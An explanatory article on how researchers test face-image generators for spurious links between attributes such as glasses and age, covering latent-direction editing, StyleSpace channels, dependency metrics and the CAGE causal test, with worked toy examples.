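# Testing Face-Image Generators for Spurious Dependence Between Attributes

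## What is a spurious dependence in an image generator?

A face-image generator is a computer model that produces pictures of people who do not exist. Engineers train it on many thousands of photographs, from which it learns what faces look like and which features tend to occur together. As a result, changing one attribute of a face, such as glasses, may also change another. Researchers call the link between the two attributes spurious when it reflects the mix of pictures in the training set and a correct edit would leave the second attribute unchanged.

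Shen, Gu and colleagues found a clear example in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019). When they added glasses to faces from an existing generator trained on celebrity portraits, the apparent age and sex also changed. Across 500,000 faces from the same generator, glasses had a correlation of 0.35 with old age and 0.47 with being male, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A longer follow-up, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), found that adding glasses raised the age score a lot, while making a face older had little effect on glasses.

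The generator has learned a real correlation, since older people do wear glasses more often. *Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild* (2022) found a moderate correlation between age and glasses in another collection of face photographs and attributed it to eyesight declining with age. But putting on glasses doesn't make a person older, so it is an error for the generator to age a face when it adds glasses.

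### How numbers become a face

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator, a network that converts a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. During training, a second network classifies images as generated or real, and engineers adjust the generator until its images are hard to distinguish from real photographs. After training, the generator is a fixed function, so the same code always produces the same face.

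*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which changes how the generator uses the code. A small network first converts the code's 512 numbers into another 512, usually written w. The model then uses w to compute "styles", settings that rescale the image features at every layer, from a coarse 4×4 grid up to the full 1024×1024 pixels. Styles at the coarse layers control pose, face shape and glasses, while those at the fine layers control mostly colour. Separate random noise determines where individual hairs and freckles appear.

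A diffusion model works by removing noise. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, give the standard recipe. Training mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε in growing proportion,

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t shrinks as the step number t rises, and a network learns to undo the mixing. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it step by step. The usual version adds a little fresh randomness at each step. A deterministic version leaves that out, so the starting noise fixes the picture, and a tester can also run the process in reverse to find the noise that corresponds to an existing photograph.

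Every step in a flow model has an exact inverse. Each image therefore has one code, which can be found by running the generator backwards (Bose, Monti and Grover, 2022, *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*). A GAN can't be run backwards this way, so editing a real photograph with one first requires searching for a code that reproduces the photograph, or training another network to find one.

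### The two face collections

Most of the tests use two sets of photographs. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, which contains about 200,000 pictures of some ten thousand celebrities. A professional labelling company marked each picture yes or no on forty attributes, including Eyeglasses, Young, Male and Gray Hair. The generator in the glasses example was trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA.

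CelebA's labels are strangers' judgements of appearance, so "Young" means that a person looked young, not that anyone verified their age. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, audited all 202,599 images and point out how little the documentation reveals about who assigned the labels or how they settled doubtful cases. They also measured correlations between the labels. Wearing Lipstick correlates at 0.80 with Heavy Makeup and at −0.79 with Male, and Eyeglasses falls into a cluster with Male and with signs of ageing such as Gray Hair.

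Karras and colleagues collected FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) for StyleGAN. It contains 70,000 faces from Flickr, with a wider spread of ages and ethnicities than CelebA-HQ and many more glasses and hats. They state that it inherits all of Flickr's biases. FFHQ came without attribute labels, so they trained forty classifiers on CelebA-HQ to identify attributes in their generated faces. The test results for a generator trained without any CelebA images can therefore depend on what CelebA's labellers considered "young".

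### Seeing and setting

The vocabulary for separating a cause from a coincidence comes mostly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, survey its use in generative models. A structural causal model gives every variable a recipe: its value is a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own. For the glasses example two recipes are enough:

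age = f(noise₁)
glasses = g(age, noise₂)

Here noise₂ covers every cause of wearing glasses other than age, such as inherited short sight or fashion. An intervention, written do(glasses = yes), deletes the second recipe, the one for glasses, and gives everybody glasses. The recipe for age stays the same, so nobody gets older. Selecting people who already wear glasses instead leaves the second recipe in force, so the group includes people who wear them because of their age.

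A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It makes them occur together even if neither affects the other, and it is most harmful when nobody has recorded it.

The average treatment effect puts a number on an intervention. Let Y₁(i) be the outcome for person i with the treatment and Y₀(i) the outcome without it. The effect is the average of the difference over everyone:

τ = E[Y₁(i) − Y₀(i)]

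Nobody can observe one person's outcomes both with and without a treatment at the same time, so researchers compare groups instead. This works only if the treated and untreated do not differ through some confounder, every kind of person has some chance of either treatment, and one person's treatment does not alter another's outcome. A generator seems to remove the obstacle, since a tester can produce the same face with and without glasses and compare the two. In Pearl's scheme, this is a counterfactual, a question about one individual with all the noise terms held at the values they had. Much of the appeal of testing generators comes from this possibility, but it also causes much of the trouble, because the generator may fail to hold everything else fixed.

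### A thousand invented faces

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 faces, where age affects whether a person wears glasses and this is the only connection between the two. Sixty percent of old people wear glasses, compared with 10% of young people.

| | Glasses | No glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Young | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 faces with glasses, 180 are old, so P(old given glasses) is 72%. Of the 750 without, 16% are old. If all 1,000 people put on glasses, 300 would still be old, so P(old under do(glasses)) is 30%. It would also be 30% if everyone took their glasses off. The average treatment effect of glasses on age is therefore zero, even though wearers are 56 percentage points more likely to be old than non-wearers.

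That calculation relied on the causal story, which is not in the table, and other stories yield the same four counts. Glasses might come first, assigned at random to a quarter of faces, and then make 72% of their wearers old, compared with 16% of everyone else. Or the source of the picture might be a confounder. Suppose 250 pictures come from an archive of retired professors, where 90% look old and 77.5% wear glasses, and 750 come from a student magazine, where the figures are 10% and 7.5%. Age and glasses are unrelated within each source, but the pooled counts are again 180, 120, 70 and 630.

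| Story behind the same 1,000 faces | P(old under do(glasses)) | P(glasses under do(old)) |
|---|---|---|
| Age drives glasses | 30% | 60% |
| Glasses drive age | 72% | 25% |
| Source of the picture drives both | 30% | 25% |

No number of additional pictures from the same sources would let us choose between the rows, but the counts do give a range. We can already see how 250 of the people look in glasses, and 180 of them are old. The table doesn't show how the other 750 would look in glasses, so anywhere from none to all of them might turn out old. P(old under do(glasses)) must therefore lie between 18% and 93%, a range that statisticians call Manski bounds.

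Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, found the same limit with real generators. Their images showed a handwritten 0 or 1 on a green or blue background, and a hidden variable influenced both digit and colour. They trained three ordinary kinds of generator to draw a requested digit, and all three reproduced the confounded mix of colours instead of the mix that follows from setting the digit. A fourth model, built around a causal diagram, came closer, but its results from different random starts clustered near one point inside the Manski bounds. The data allowed a much wider range of answers, so agreement between training runs was not evidence that the answer was right.

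### World, dataset and generator

Three questions about glasses and age need separate answers: whether one causes the other in the world, whether they occur together in the dataset, and whether changing one in the generator changes the other.

A dataset can depart from the world simply through who got photographed. *InterFaceGAN* reports that smiling and sex show no correlation in CelebA-HQ but do in FFHQ. Men and women did not change their habits between the two collections; the choice of pictures differed. (Even that comparison depends on the measuring. Bose and colleagues describe smiling and sex as highly correlated in CelebA-HQ.)

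The step from dataset to generator is less obvious, because one might expect a model that reproduces the data perfectly to have absorbed whatever lies behind the data. It need not. Training rewards a generator for producing the right pictures in the right proportions, and very different mechanisms can do that. Take two toy generators, each fed two random numbers u and v between 0 and 1:

- Generator A makes the face old if u is below 0.3. It then adds glasses if v is below 0.6 for an old face, or below 0.1 for a young one.
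- Generator B adds glasses if u is below 0.25. It then makes the face old if v is below 0.72 with glasses, or below 0.16 without.

Both generators produce on average 180 old faces with glasses per thousand and match the rest of the table too, so training on finished pictures alone gives no basis for choosing between them. To add glasses in generator A, a tester changes v, which leaves age alone. In generator B, the tester has to change u, which also switches 56 out of every 100 faces from young to old. Bose and colleagues write that, without special guarantees, the causal structure inside a generator can be "arbitrarily different" from the one that produced the data. The glasses example looks more like generator B, with glasses affecting age, whereas eyesight would suggest that age affects whether someone wears glasses.

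Matching the data can even push a generator towards entangled attributes. Karras and colleagues imagine a training set with no long-haired men. Codes are drawn from a fixed random distribution, and any code might come up, so no region of the code space may produce a long-haired man if the generator is to match the data. The mapping from codes to faces has to be warped to leave out that combination. A tester who changes a man's code to lengthen his hair is then likely to get a woman. StyleGAN's intermediate numbers w avoid this constraint because training can shape their distribution, and Karras and colleagues measured less entanglement there. However, Shen and colleagues still found age and glasses entangled in StyleGAN.

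Two attributes can also occur together in a generator's output without changing together under an edit. Using their test, CAGE, Bose and colleagues judged sex and smiling to be independent inside a StyleGAN2 model, although the two were correlated in both its training data and its pictures. Counting how often attributes occur together therefore can't replace changing one and checking whether the other changes.

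### Where a tester can intervene

One way to make the change is to edit the latent code. Shen and colleagues shift the code z to z + αn, where n is a fixed direction along which glasses tend to appear and α sets the size of the shift. The tester directly sets only the code. Whether the shift amounts to do(glasses) depends on whether n represents glasses alone or also being older and male, as glasses wearers in CelebA-HQ often are, and the formula is the same in both cases.

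Other models accept attributes as explicit inputs, such as a switch for glasses or for sex. *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu, 2024) uses causal methods to look for spurious correlations among the input features of generators pretrained on CelebA. A switch allows a cleaner experiment because the tester can flip it and keep every other input the same. But the model learned what the switch means from labels and pictures that occurred together. If a generator trained on the thousand invented faces drew a new face for each request for glasses, it would return an old face 72% of the time, which is correct by the standards of its training. The tester has intervened on the model, but the result is the dataset's conditional frequency, which describes how often people with glasses are old and not what effect glasses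 have. The digit generators of Chen and colleagues failed in this way.

The newest systems edit images according to written instructions. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) gave six text-guided editors sequences of four instructions about hair, accessories and pose. The editors made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, typically changing the hair colour when the instruction mentioned only hairstyle. The tester controls only the wording in these systems. An editor might change the colour because that colour and hairstyle often appear together in its training pictures, or because it treats the name of the hairstyle as implying a colour, and the edited image looks the same in both cases.

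### Spurious by which standard?

Each of these tests requires measuring the attributes in the resulting image, usually with a classifier, and that measurement can itself introduce the dependence being tested. Ha and Bender edited CelebA-HQ faces to find which features influence a model that predicts a number from an image, and the edits exposed spurious correlations in that model. Shen and colleagues scored age with a classifier trained on CelebA's labels, in which glasses and signs of ageing are correlated, so part of the link they measured between glasses and age could come from the classifier.

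Even if unrequested changes could be measured perfectly, deciding which are spurious would still require a definition. Nair and colleagues use a strict rule that an editor should change only the requested attribute, and they treat any other changes as "indicative of spurious correlations". A causal rule would instead allow changes that the requested change would cause in reality. Under both rules, it is an error if adding glasses makes a face look older. The rules can differ when an editor is asked to make a face older and also adds glasses. The strict rule counts the glasses as an error, but the causal rule can allow them because ageing weakens eyesight. It would still be an error under the causal rule if every face made older also gained glasses.

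## How can a tester change an attribute in a generator that has no attribute inputs?

Most face GANs have no input for glasses, so a tester has to find which changes to the latent code make them appear. Shen and colleagues published InterFaceGAN, which became the standard method for this. They used a classifier to label a large batch of generated faces, then fitted a simple statistical model relating the labels to the latent codes, without changing the generator.

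### Finding a latent direction

For each attribute, the recipe has five steps.

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate a face from each. The number is so large partly because glasses are rare in the output of a generator trained on CelebA-HQ.
2. Score every face with an attribute classifier. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on CelebA's labels for smiling, age, sex and glasses. They added head pose, which they computed from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth.
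3. Keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The classifier is less reliable on the faces in between, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine to the codes of 70% of these faces. This is a method that finds a flat boundary between two groups of points. In a space of 512 dimensions the boundary is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a straight line that divides a sheet of paper.
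5. Take the boundary's normal, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to it. This is the direction n in the shift from z to z + αn.

Flat boundaries worked well on extreme faces, though it isn't obvious that they should. On the 30% of these faces held back from the fitting, the boundaries agreed with the classifier 95.6% of the time for glasses and 97.9% for age. On the other 480,000 faces, agreement fell to 80.1% and 75.3%. Many of those faces are ambiguous, so some of the drop may come from the classifier.

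The recipe assumes that the attribute's score is proportional to the code's signed distance from the boundary:

score(z) = λ · nᵀz

Here nᵀz is the distance and λ is a constant for the attribute, so moving the code by α raises the score by λα. This relation can hold only over a limited range. A randomly drawn code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from a given boundary, and when Shen and colleagues pushed codes past that distance, the faces stopped looking like the same person. A tester who uses too large an α will therefore see many unrequested changes that have little to do with the generator's ordinary output.

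### Removing a second attribute from the direction

The normals for two attributes can overlap, and the overlap is measured by n₁ᵀn₂, the cosine of the angle between them. In the generator trained on CelebA-HQ, it was 0.38 for glasses and old age, 0.52 for glasses and being male, and 0.49 for old age and being male. Smiling and pose barely overlapped with any other attribute. Under the linear assumption, moving a code one unit towards glasses also moves it 0.38 units towards old age and 0.52 units towards male.

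The remedy is to subtract the overlap:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

The new direction is perpendicular to n₂, because n₂ᵀn₁′ = n₁ᵀn₂ − n₁ᵀn₂ = 0. For glasses and age, the tester subtracts 0.38 times the age direction from the glasses direction. Each unit of the remainder has about 86% (1 − 0.38²) of the original effect on glasses and, if the linear assumption holds, no effect on age.

To protect two attributes at once, the tester has to subtract the glasses direction's projection onto the plane that contains both attribute directions. With these cosines, that means subtracting 0.16 of the age direction and 0.44 of the male direction, which leaves 71% of the effect on glasses. Subtracting 0.38 of the age direction and 0.52 of the male direction would overshoot because those two directions overlap, and each unit of the edit would move the face about a quarter of a unit towards young.

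In Shen and colleagues' examples, the projected direction adds glasses without visibly changing age or sex. But it protects only the attributes on the tester's list. When they edited sex while holding age and glasses fixed, the hair of one face blurred into the background, and *InterFaceGAN* suggests adding the background to the list. The tester also now has two directions for glasses, only one of which ages the face, and neither is guaranteed to be do(glasses).

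Projection fails on StyleGAN's intermediate numbers w. Almost all the boundaries there were already at right angles, so projection had almost nothing to subtract, but making a face older still added glasses. Shen and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that already included glasses, and that this combined direction happened to be at right angles to the one for glasses alone. Checking the geometry of the latent space is therefore a poor substitute for generating the edited faces and scoring them again.

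### From Z to W to S

A tester can intervene in more places in StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. The random codes z form a space called Z, the intermediate numbers w form a space called W, and the styles that the layers compute from w form a third space, called S or StyleSpace. Each style scales one channel, which is one of the grids of numbers, or feature maps, that a layer processes in parallel. In a generator with 1024×1024 output, S has 9,088 dimensions, of which 6,048 scale feature maps and 3,040 control the conversion to colour.

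Editing only some layers narrows the effect. *InterFaceGAN* reports that moving w along the pose direction raised the pose score by 0.51 when the change was applied to all 18 layers of StyleGAN, and by 0.42 when it was applied to only the first two. Those two layers accounted for almost none of the effect on smiling.

A single channel of S is narrower still. Changing one number in w alters styles throughout the generator, since every layer computes its styles from w. Changing one number in S rescales one feature map. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, worked out why the result tends to stay in one part of the face. If the style of channel i changes by Δsᵢ, the layer's output changes roughly in proportion to

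Δsᵢ · (Wᵢ ⋆ Fᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the feature map, Wᵢ is a small filter and ⋆ means sliding the filter across the map. The filter combines only neighbouring points, so wherever the map is close to zero, the change is too. Rescaling a map that is active only around the mouth will mostly change the mouth.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) compared the latent spaces of a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. They drew 500,000 codes, recorded the matching points in W and S, and scored every face with 40 classifiers for CelebA's attributes. They dropped nine attributes that were too rare or too common in the generated faces, which left 31. For each of these, they kept the most positive 2% and the most negative 2% of faces and trained models to predict the attribute from the latent numbers. They summarised the results with three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is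 high if each latent number matters for at most one attribute, completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one latent number, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

| Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Accuracy is nearly equal for W and S, so the advantage of S comes from how it arranges the information. The scores depend on which faces and attributes are tested. In a second comparison, with 25 attributes and somewhat less natural faces, S had a disentanglement score of 0.63.

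To find out which channels act locally, Wu and colleagues computed where in the picture a small change to each channel would have the most effect, and compared that area with an automatic map of hair, mouth, clothes and other regions. They called a channel locally active if it matched the same region in most of 1,000 faces and matched the next most common region at most half as often. Of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps, 1,871 (31%) were locally active, while none of the colour channels were. About 35% of the locally active channels controlled clothes and 21% controlled hair.

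A channel that acts on the eye region may still do something other than add glasses, so a tester also needs to match channels to attributes. To do this, Wu and colleagues took example faces with a given attribute and measured how many standard deviations each channel's value lay from its average over all generated faces. They ranked the channels by the mean of this difference divided by its spread across the examples, then checked the top 30 visually. They usually needed only 10 to 30 example faces, whereas InterFaceGAN uses 20,000.

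They found at least one single-channel control for 16 of 26 attributes, including glasses, smiling, grey hair and sex. The control for earrings remained entangled with sex. They found no single channel for "young", which makes sense because apparent age depends on features all over the face. They did find separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, all of which are correlated with age in FFHQ. A tester who wants to make a face older through S must therefore choose which signs of age to include, and whether glasses are one of them.

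### Attribute Dependency

Several methods can make the same edit, so Wu and colleagues proposed a common measure of what else changes, called Attribute Dependency (AD). AD uses logits, a classifier's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so a lipstick classifier can give almost the same probability for light and heavy lipstick even when the logits differ.

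Let t be the target attribute and lᵢ the logit for attribute i. Let σ(lᵢ) be that logit's standard deviation over a large set of generated faces. The tester edits each face until the target's logit has moved by a fixed amount, Δl_t = r · σ(l_t), and then records the change Δlᵢ in each of the k other attributes. The two versions of the measure are

mean-AD = E[ (1/k) Σ |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ) ]

max-AD = E[ max |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ) ],

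where the sum and the maximum cover every attribute except t, and E is the average over faces. Wu and colleagues print the formulas without the absolute-value bars, though they describe the quantity as the magnitude of a change.

Suppose a tester adds glasses to one face with r = 1. If the standard deviation of the glasses logit is 4.0, the tester increases the strength of the edit until that logit has moved by 4.0 towards glasses. Invented readings for three other attributes might be:

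| Other attribute | Change in logit | Standard deviation | Size of change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | +1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Male | +1.2 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Smiling | −0.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For this face, the average is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.3, and the maximum is 0.6. Without the absolute-value bars, the drop in smiling would cancel part of the rise in age, and the average would be 0.23. The choice of attributes affects the average even more. If the tester had measured 27 further attributes and none had changed, the average would have fallen to 0.03 while the maximum stayed at 0.6. Mean-AD can therefore be low even when glasses and age are strongly linked, and mean-AD values are comparable only if they use the same list of attributes.

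Fixing the change in the target makes the comparison between methods fair, because a weak edit would otherwise appear to affect other attributes less. Wu and colleagues set r between 0.25 and 1, searched for the edit strength that produced the required change to within 5% of a standard deviation, and used the same 3,000 faces for every method. They also included a control with r = 0, in which only the random noise behind details such as skin texture changed, so any dependency measured there is jitter in the classifiers.

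On this measure, single channels beat InterFaceGAN for sex, grey hair and lipstick at every strength tested. They also beat GANSpace, which finds the main axes of variation in the codes without labels and leaves a person to name them. In the pictures, InterFaceGAN added wrinkles when it turned hair grey, and GANSpace aged the rest of the face. Single channels appeared to change only the hair.

### How the methods compared

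Single channels did less well in later comparisons. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (*Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, 2022) took 3,000 faces that their classifiers placed close to the dividing line on sex, smiling, glasses and age. They edited one randomly chosen attribute of each face until its label flipped. They counted an edit as correct only if the target's label changed and the other three labels did not.

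| Method | Sex | Smiling | Glasses | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 58.6% | 90.3% | 59.5% | 56.2% |
| GANSpace | 27.7% | 61.5% | no control found | 0.6% |
| StyleSpace, single channel | 8.1% | 73.9% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| Gradient method | 69.4% | 92.5% | 66.3% | 61.4% |

The paper introduced the gradient method, which recomputes the direction at every step from a small classifier trained on the codes, instead of using one fixed direction for all faces. It then sets to zero the latent numbers that matter most for the attributes the tester wants to protect.

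These percentages count an edit as a failure if it doesn't flip the target or if it also flips another attribute. Single channels can have a low AD and still score 8.1% on sex largely because many of the edits didn't change the sex label. Starting near the dividing line also makes it easy for a small drift in another attribute to flip its label. InterFaceGAN's 59.5% for glasses therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the edits had a serious side effect. Still, the scores for smiling differ greatly from those for the other three attributes, which fits the earlier finding that smiling overlaps little with them.

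Chen, Jiang and colleagues also noticed that moving the code further in the "remove glasses" direction generally made a person who wore no glasses look younger. A tester who applies a fixed step to every face, with or without glasses, will also measure this effect.

*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (Yan, Zhao and Shen, 2023) accounts for weak edits by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in the other attributes, both measured in standard deviations. A higher ratio means a cleaner edit. The paper compares the channel StyleSpace chooses with one chosen for its influence on an attribute classifier.

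| Attribute edited | Ratio, StyleSpace's channel | Ratio, channel picked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.53 | 7.31 |
| Smiling | 2.46 | 8.42 |
| Sex | 1.89 | 4.54 |

A ratio of 0.53 means that the edit changed other attributes more, on average, than it changed glasses. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' list of four channels that control glasses, two of which also appear in Yan and colleagues' list. The discrepancy may depend on which of the four channels were tested. The exact ratios deserve little weight because there were only 20 to 50 faces per attribute.

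Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean edits and effective ones on 3,000 faces. When turning hair black, InterFaceGAN in W succeeded 93% of the time, with a mean-AD of 0.23. StyleSpace, which edits a single channel, had a lower mean-AD of 0.16 but succeeded only 58% of the time, because many faces stopped looking realistic before the target's logit had moved far enough. Their method, which edits several channels together and adjusts the feature maps to fit the region, had a mean-AD of 0.14 and succeeded 84% of the time. It also kept more of the pixel change inside the intended region. When making eyebrows bushier, 58% of the change was in the eyebrows, compared with 31% for StyleSpace and 5% for InterFaceGAN in W.

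### Wrinkles from glasses, squints from wrinkles

Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, encountered unrequested changes while using a generator to study how strongly single attributes affect the Fréchet distance, a widely used score for how much two sets of images differ. They needed counterfactual pairs, so they first generated 1,427 base faces with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, all with light skin and short hair and without glasses, hats, make-up or facial hair, and had people check them. They then edited each face for twelve attributes, choosing for each attribute whichever of three editing methods seemed best at leaving the other attributes unchanged.

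To add glasses and wrinkles, Kabra and Balakrishnan used StyleCLIP, which turns a pair of text descriptions into a change to StyleGAN2's channels. The descriptions were "face" and "face with eyeglasses" for glasses, and "face with skin" and "face with wrinkly skin" for wrinkles (supplement to *F?D*). Adding glasses made the skin more wrinkled, which they attributed to the correlation between age and wearing glasses. Adding wrinkles also made the eyes squint.

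They report both effects without saying how many faces were affected or how badly. The changes appeared even though they had screened the base faces and chosen the editing method specifically to avoid them. As a result, any distance measured for glasses with these pairs includes some contribution from wrinkles. They defend the approach by arguing that correlations in real photographs are even stronger, which is reasonable if the alternative is to compare real people with and without glasses.

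### Sparse edits

All of these measurements come from GANs, which diffusion models have since overtaken as the leading image generators. Diffusion editors also use latent directions. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) extracts directions for age, sex and smiling from a diffusion model's weights, so they don't depend on which faces a tester samples. Other diffusion editors still fit a linear classifier to examples with and without the attribute, much as InterFaceGAN did. According to *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), those directions remain coupled, so editing one attribute can still alter others.

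Much of the recent work tries to reduce the coupling by making edits sparse, which means changing a few latent numbers and leaving the rest unchanged. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025) applied this to StyleGAN2. They tested it by adding bangs to images of men from CelebA-HQ, which is hard because most people with bangs in the training data are women. An existing text-guided method also gave the men make-up and altered their facial structure. That method penalised the overall size of the latent change, which allowed many small changes across all 18 layers. Shabrina and colleagues applied the same edit only in layers 4 to 7 (counting from 0), which mostly control hairstyle and mid-level facial features.

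In their examples, the edit adds bangs without adding make-up. Their measurements are weaker evidence than these images. The L1 norm of the change (the sum of its entries' absolute values) fell from 0.152 to 0.041, and the L2 norm (its straight-line length) fell from 23.1 to 13.2. Both norms measure the edit to the code, which is bound to be smaller when it is confined to four of the 18 layers. They also report almost no change in sex and make-up, but they measured this in the layers they associate with those attributes, which their method had locked. They did not score the finished faces for either attribute, so changing layers 4 to 7 may still make a face more feminine as well as changing the hair.

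The usual tool in diffusion models is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense list of numbers as a much longer list, almost all zeros, in which each non-zero entry should stand for one recognisable feature. *SAEdit* (2025) applies one to the text side of a text-to-image model. It compares the sparse lists for two prompts, such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", keeps only the entries that account for the difference, and adds them to the word for the person at whatever strength the user wants. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that sparse directions of this kind did better than the raw text representation of the same attribute, on every attribute and metric tested.

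*CASL* (2026) comes closest to a tester's aims. It pairs each attribute with the single sparse number that matches it best, then edits that number to check whether it controls the attribute. On 32 CelebA-HQ images per attribute, these edits changed less of the image and preserved the person's identity better than the methods it was compared with. Editing precision improved most on entangled attributes such as "young" and "blond hair". The experiment also included a baseline for the drift caused by converting a photograph into the model's code and back, which a tester would otherwise mistake for an effect of the edit. However, overall image change and identity are coarse measures, and an edit that added glasses and a few wrinkles could do well on both.

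## Can a test tell which of two attributes drives the other?

In *InterFaceGAN*'s tests, adding glasses affected age far more than ageing a face affected glasses, which might mean that glasses drive age inside the generator. Bose and colleagues designed CAGE, a test based on such asymmetries. It has three possible outcomes for any two attributes: the first drives the second, the second drives the first, or neither affects the other.

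The test's result applies only to the generator, not to its training data or the world. Komanduri and colleagues contrast CAGE with CausalGAN and CausalVAE, whose users decide in advance which variables are causally related. CAGE needs a trained generator, full access to its latent codes, and some photographs labelled yes or no for each attribute.

### From two classifiers to one score

The simplest version of the test uses flat boundaries, as InterFaceGAN does.

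1. Find the latent code of each labelled photograph.
2. Fit two classifiers to these codes, one for attribute m₁ and one for m₂. Each has a boundary with a normal of length 1, called h₁ or h₂.
3. Draw a large number of new random codes from the generator's usual distribution.
4. Shift each code z a distance α towards having m₁, giving z + αh₁, and the same distance away from it, giving z − αh₁. Read off the probability of m₂ after each shift.
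5. Repeat step 4 with the attributes swapped, shifting along h₂ and reading off m₁.

Bose and colleagues write do(m₁ = 1) and do(m₁ = 0) for the two shifts in step 4. The effect on a single face i, which they call the generative individual treatment effect, is

GITE(m₁ → m₂) = m₂(i; do(m₁ = 1)) − m₂(i; do(m₁ = 0)).

The average over all the sampled faces is the generative average treatment effect, or GATE:

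GATE(m₁ → m₂) = E[m₂(i; do(m₁ = 1)) − m₂(i; do(m₁ = 0))].

It has the same form as the ordinary average treatment effect. The direction score compares the two GATEs:

τ = |GATE(m₁ → m₂)| − |GATE(m₂ → m₁)|.

A positive score means that m₁ drives m₂, and a negative score means that m₂ drives m₁. This is because changing a cause should alter its effect, but changing an effect should not alter its cause.

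The toy generators A and B show how this would work with perfect edits. Generator A picks the age first. Setting every face to old instead of young raises the share with glasses from 10% to 60%, a GATE of 0.5, while setting glasses has no effect on age. The score for age driving glasses is therefore 0.5. In generator B, setting glasses raises the share of old faces from 16% to 72%, while setting age has no effect on glasses, so the score is 0.56 in the opposite direction. The test can therefore distinguish the two generators even though they produce the same mix of faces. However, a real tester can't change u or v directly and has to assume that a shift along h₁ has the same effect.

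The score can mislead even if the shifts are good. If an edit makes half the faces look older and the other half younger by the same amount, the GATE is zero. Because the score uses absolute values, an effect in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the right direction. The two GATEs also come from different classifiers, so the score can be positive only because one classifier responds more steeply than the other.

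The tester can measure the second attribute from either the shifted code or the image generated from it. Bose and colleagues allow both, but their pseudocode uses the classifier that works on codes, so a tester who follows it can compute the direction score without looking at any faces.

### Shuffled labels

Even unrelated attributes will have a GATE slightly different from zero. To find out how large a GATE could arise by chance, Bose and colleagues shuffle the labels of the supposed cause among the photographs and repeat the analysis. The shuffled labels no longer match the photographs, so the fitted direction is effectively random. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of GATEs for an attribute with no effect, and the p-value is the share of these GATEs that are at least as large as the real one. For faces, they used 100 random directions.

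Shuffling destroys every association between the labels and the pictures, whether causal or not. The test therefore measures whether shifting along the glasses direction changes age more than shifting along a random direction would. That baseline is easy to exceed in a space of 512 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 (1/√512) with any other direction. Shen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.38 between glasses and old age in their generator. Two attributes that merely occur together in the training data could easily pass the test.

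A significant GATE also does not show which attribute drives the other, because both GATEs can be far larger than chance would produce and nearly equal to each other. To tell the direction, a tester would need a margin of error for the difference between the two GATEs.

### What has to hold

The test inherits the conditions that apply to any average treatment effect, including the absence of confounders. Bose and colleagues add three conditions of their own:

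- A flat boundary in the latent space must separate faces with the attribute from faces without it.
- The generator must produce good images from every part of its latent space. Otherwise the measured effect may come from a damaged picture.
- The classifiers must be accurate and calibrated, which means that an attribute is present in 80% of the cases to which they give a probability of 0.8.

Bose and colleagues concede that nobody can fully verify these conditions on real photographs, and rely on the general quality of modern generators and classifiers. The second condition is especially demanding because the test needs combinations that are rare in the training data, such as women with moustaches. Karras and colleagues' argument about long-haired men gives a reason to doubt that the condition holds for such combinations.

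### Two cases with a known answer

Bose and colleagues first used points on a plane to check whether the test gives the right direction. Each point came from one of two groups, a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters or a mixture of three. The group was the cause, and the effect was whether the average of the point's two coordinates fell below a threshold. They trained a masked autoregressive flow, a flow model that handles its variables in sequence, on 5,000 points. The GATE from group to position was much larger than the GATEs from shuffled labels, and the direction score was positive, the correct sign.

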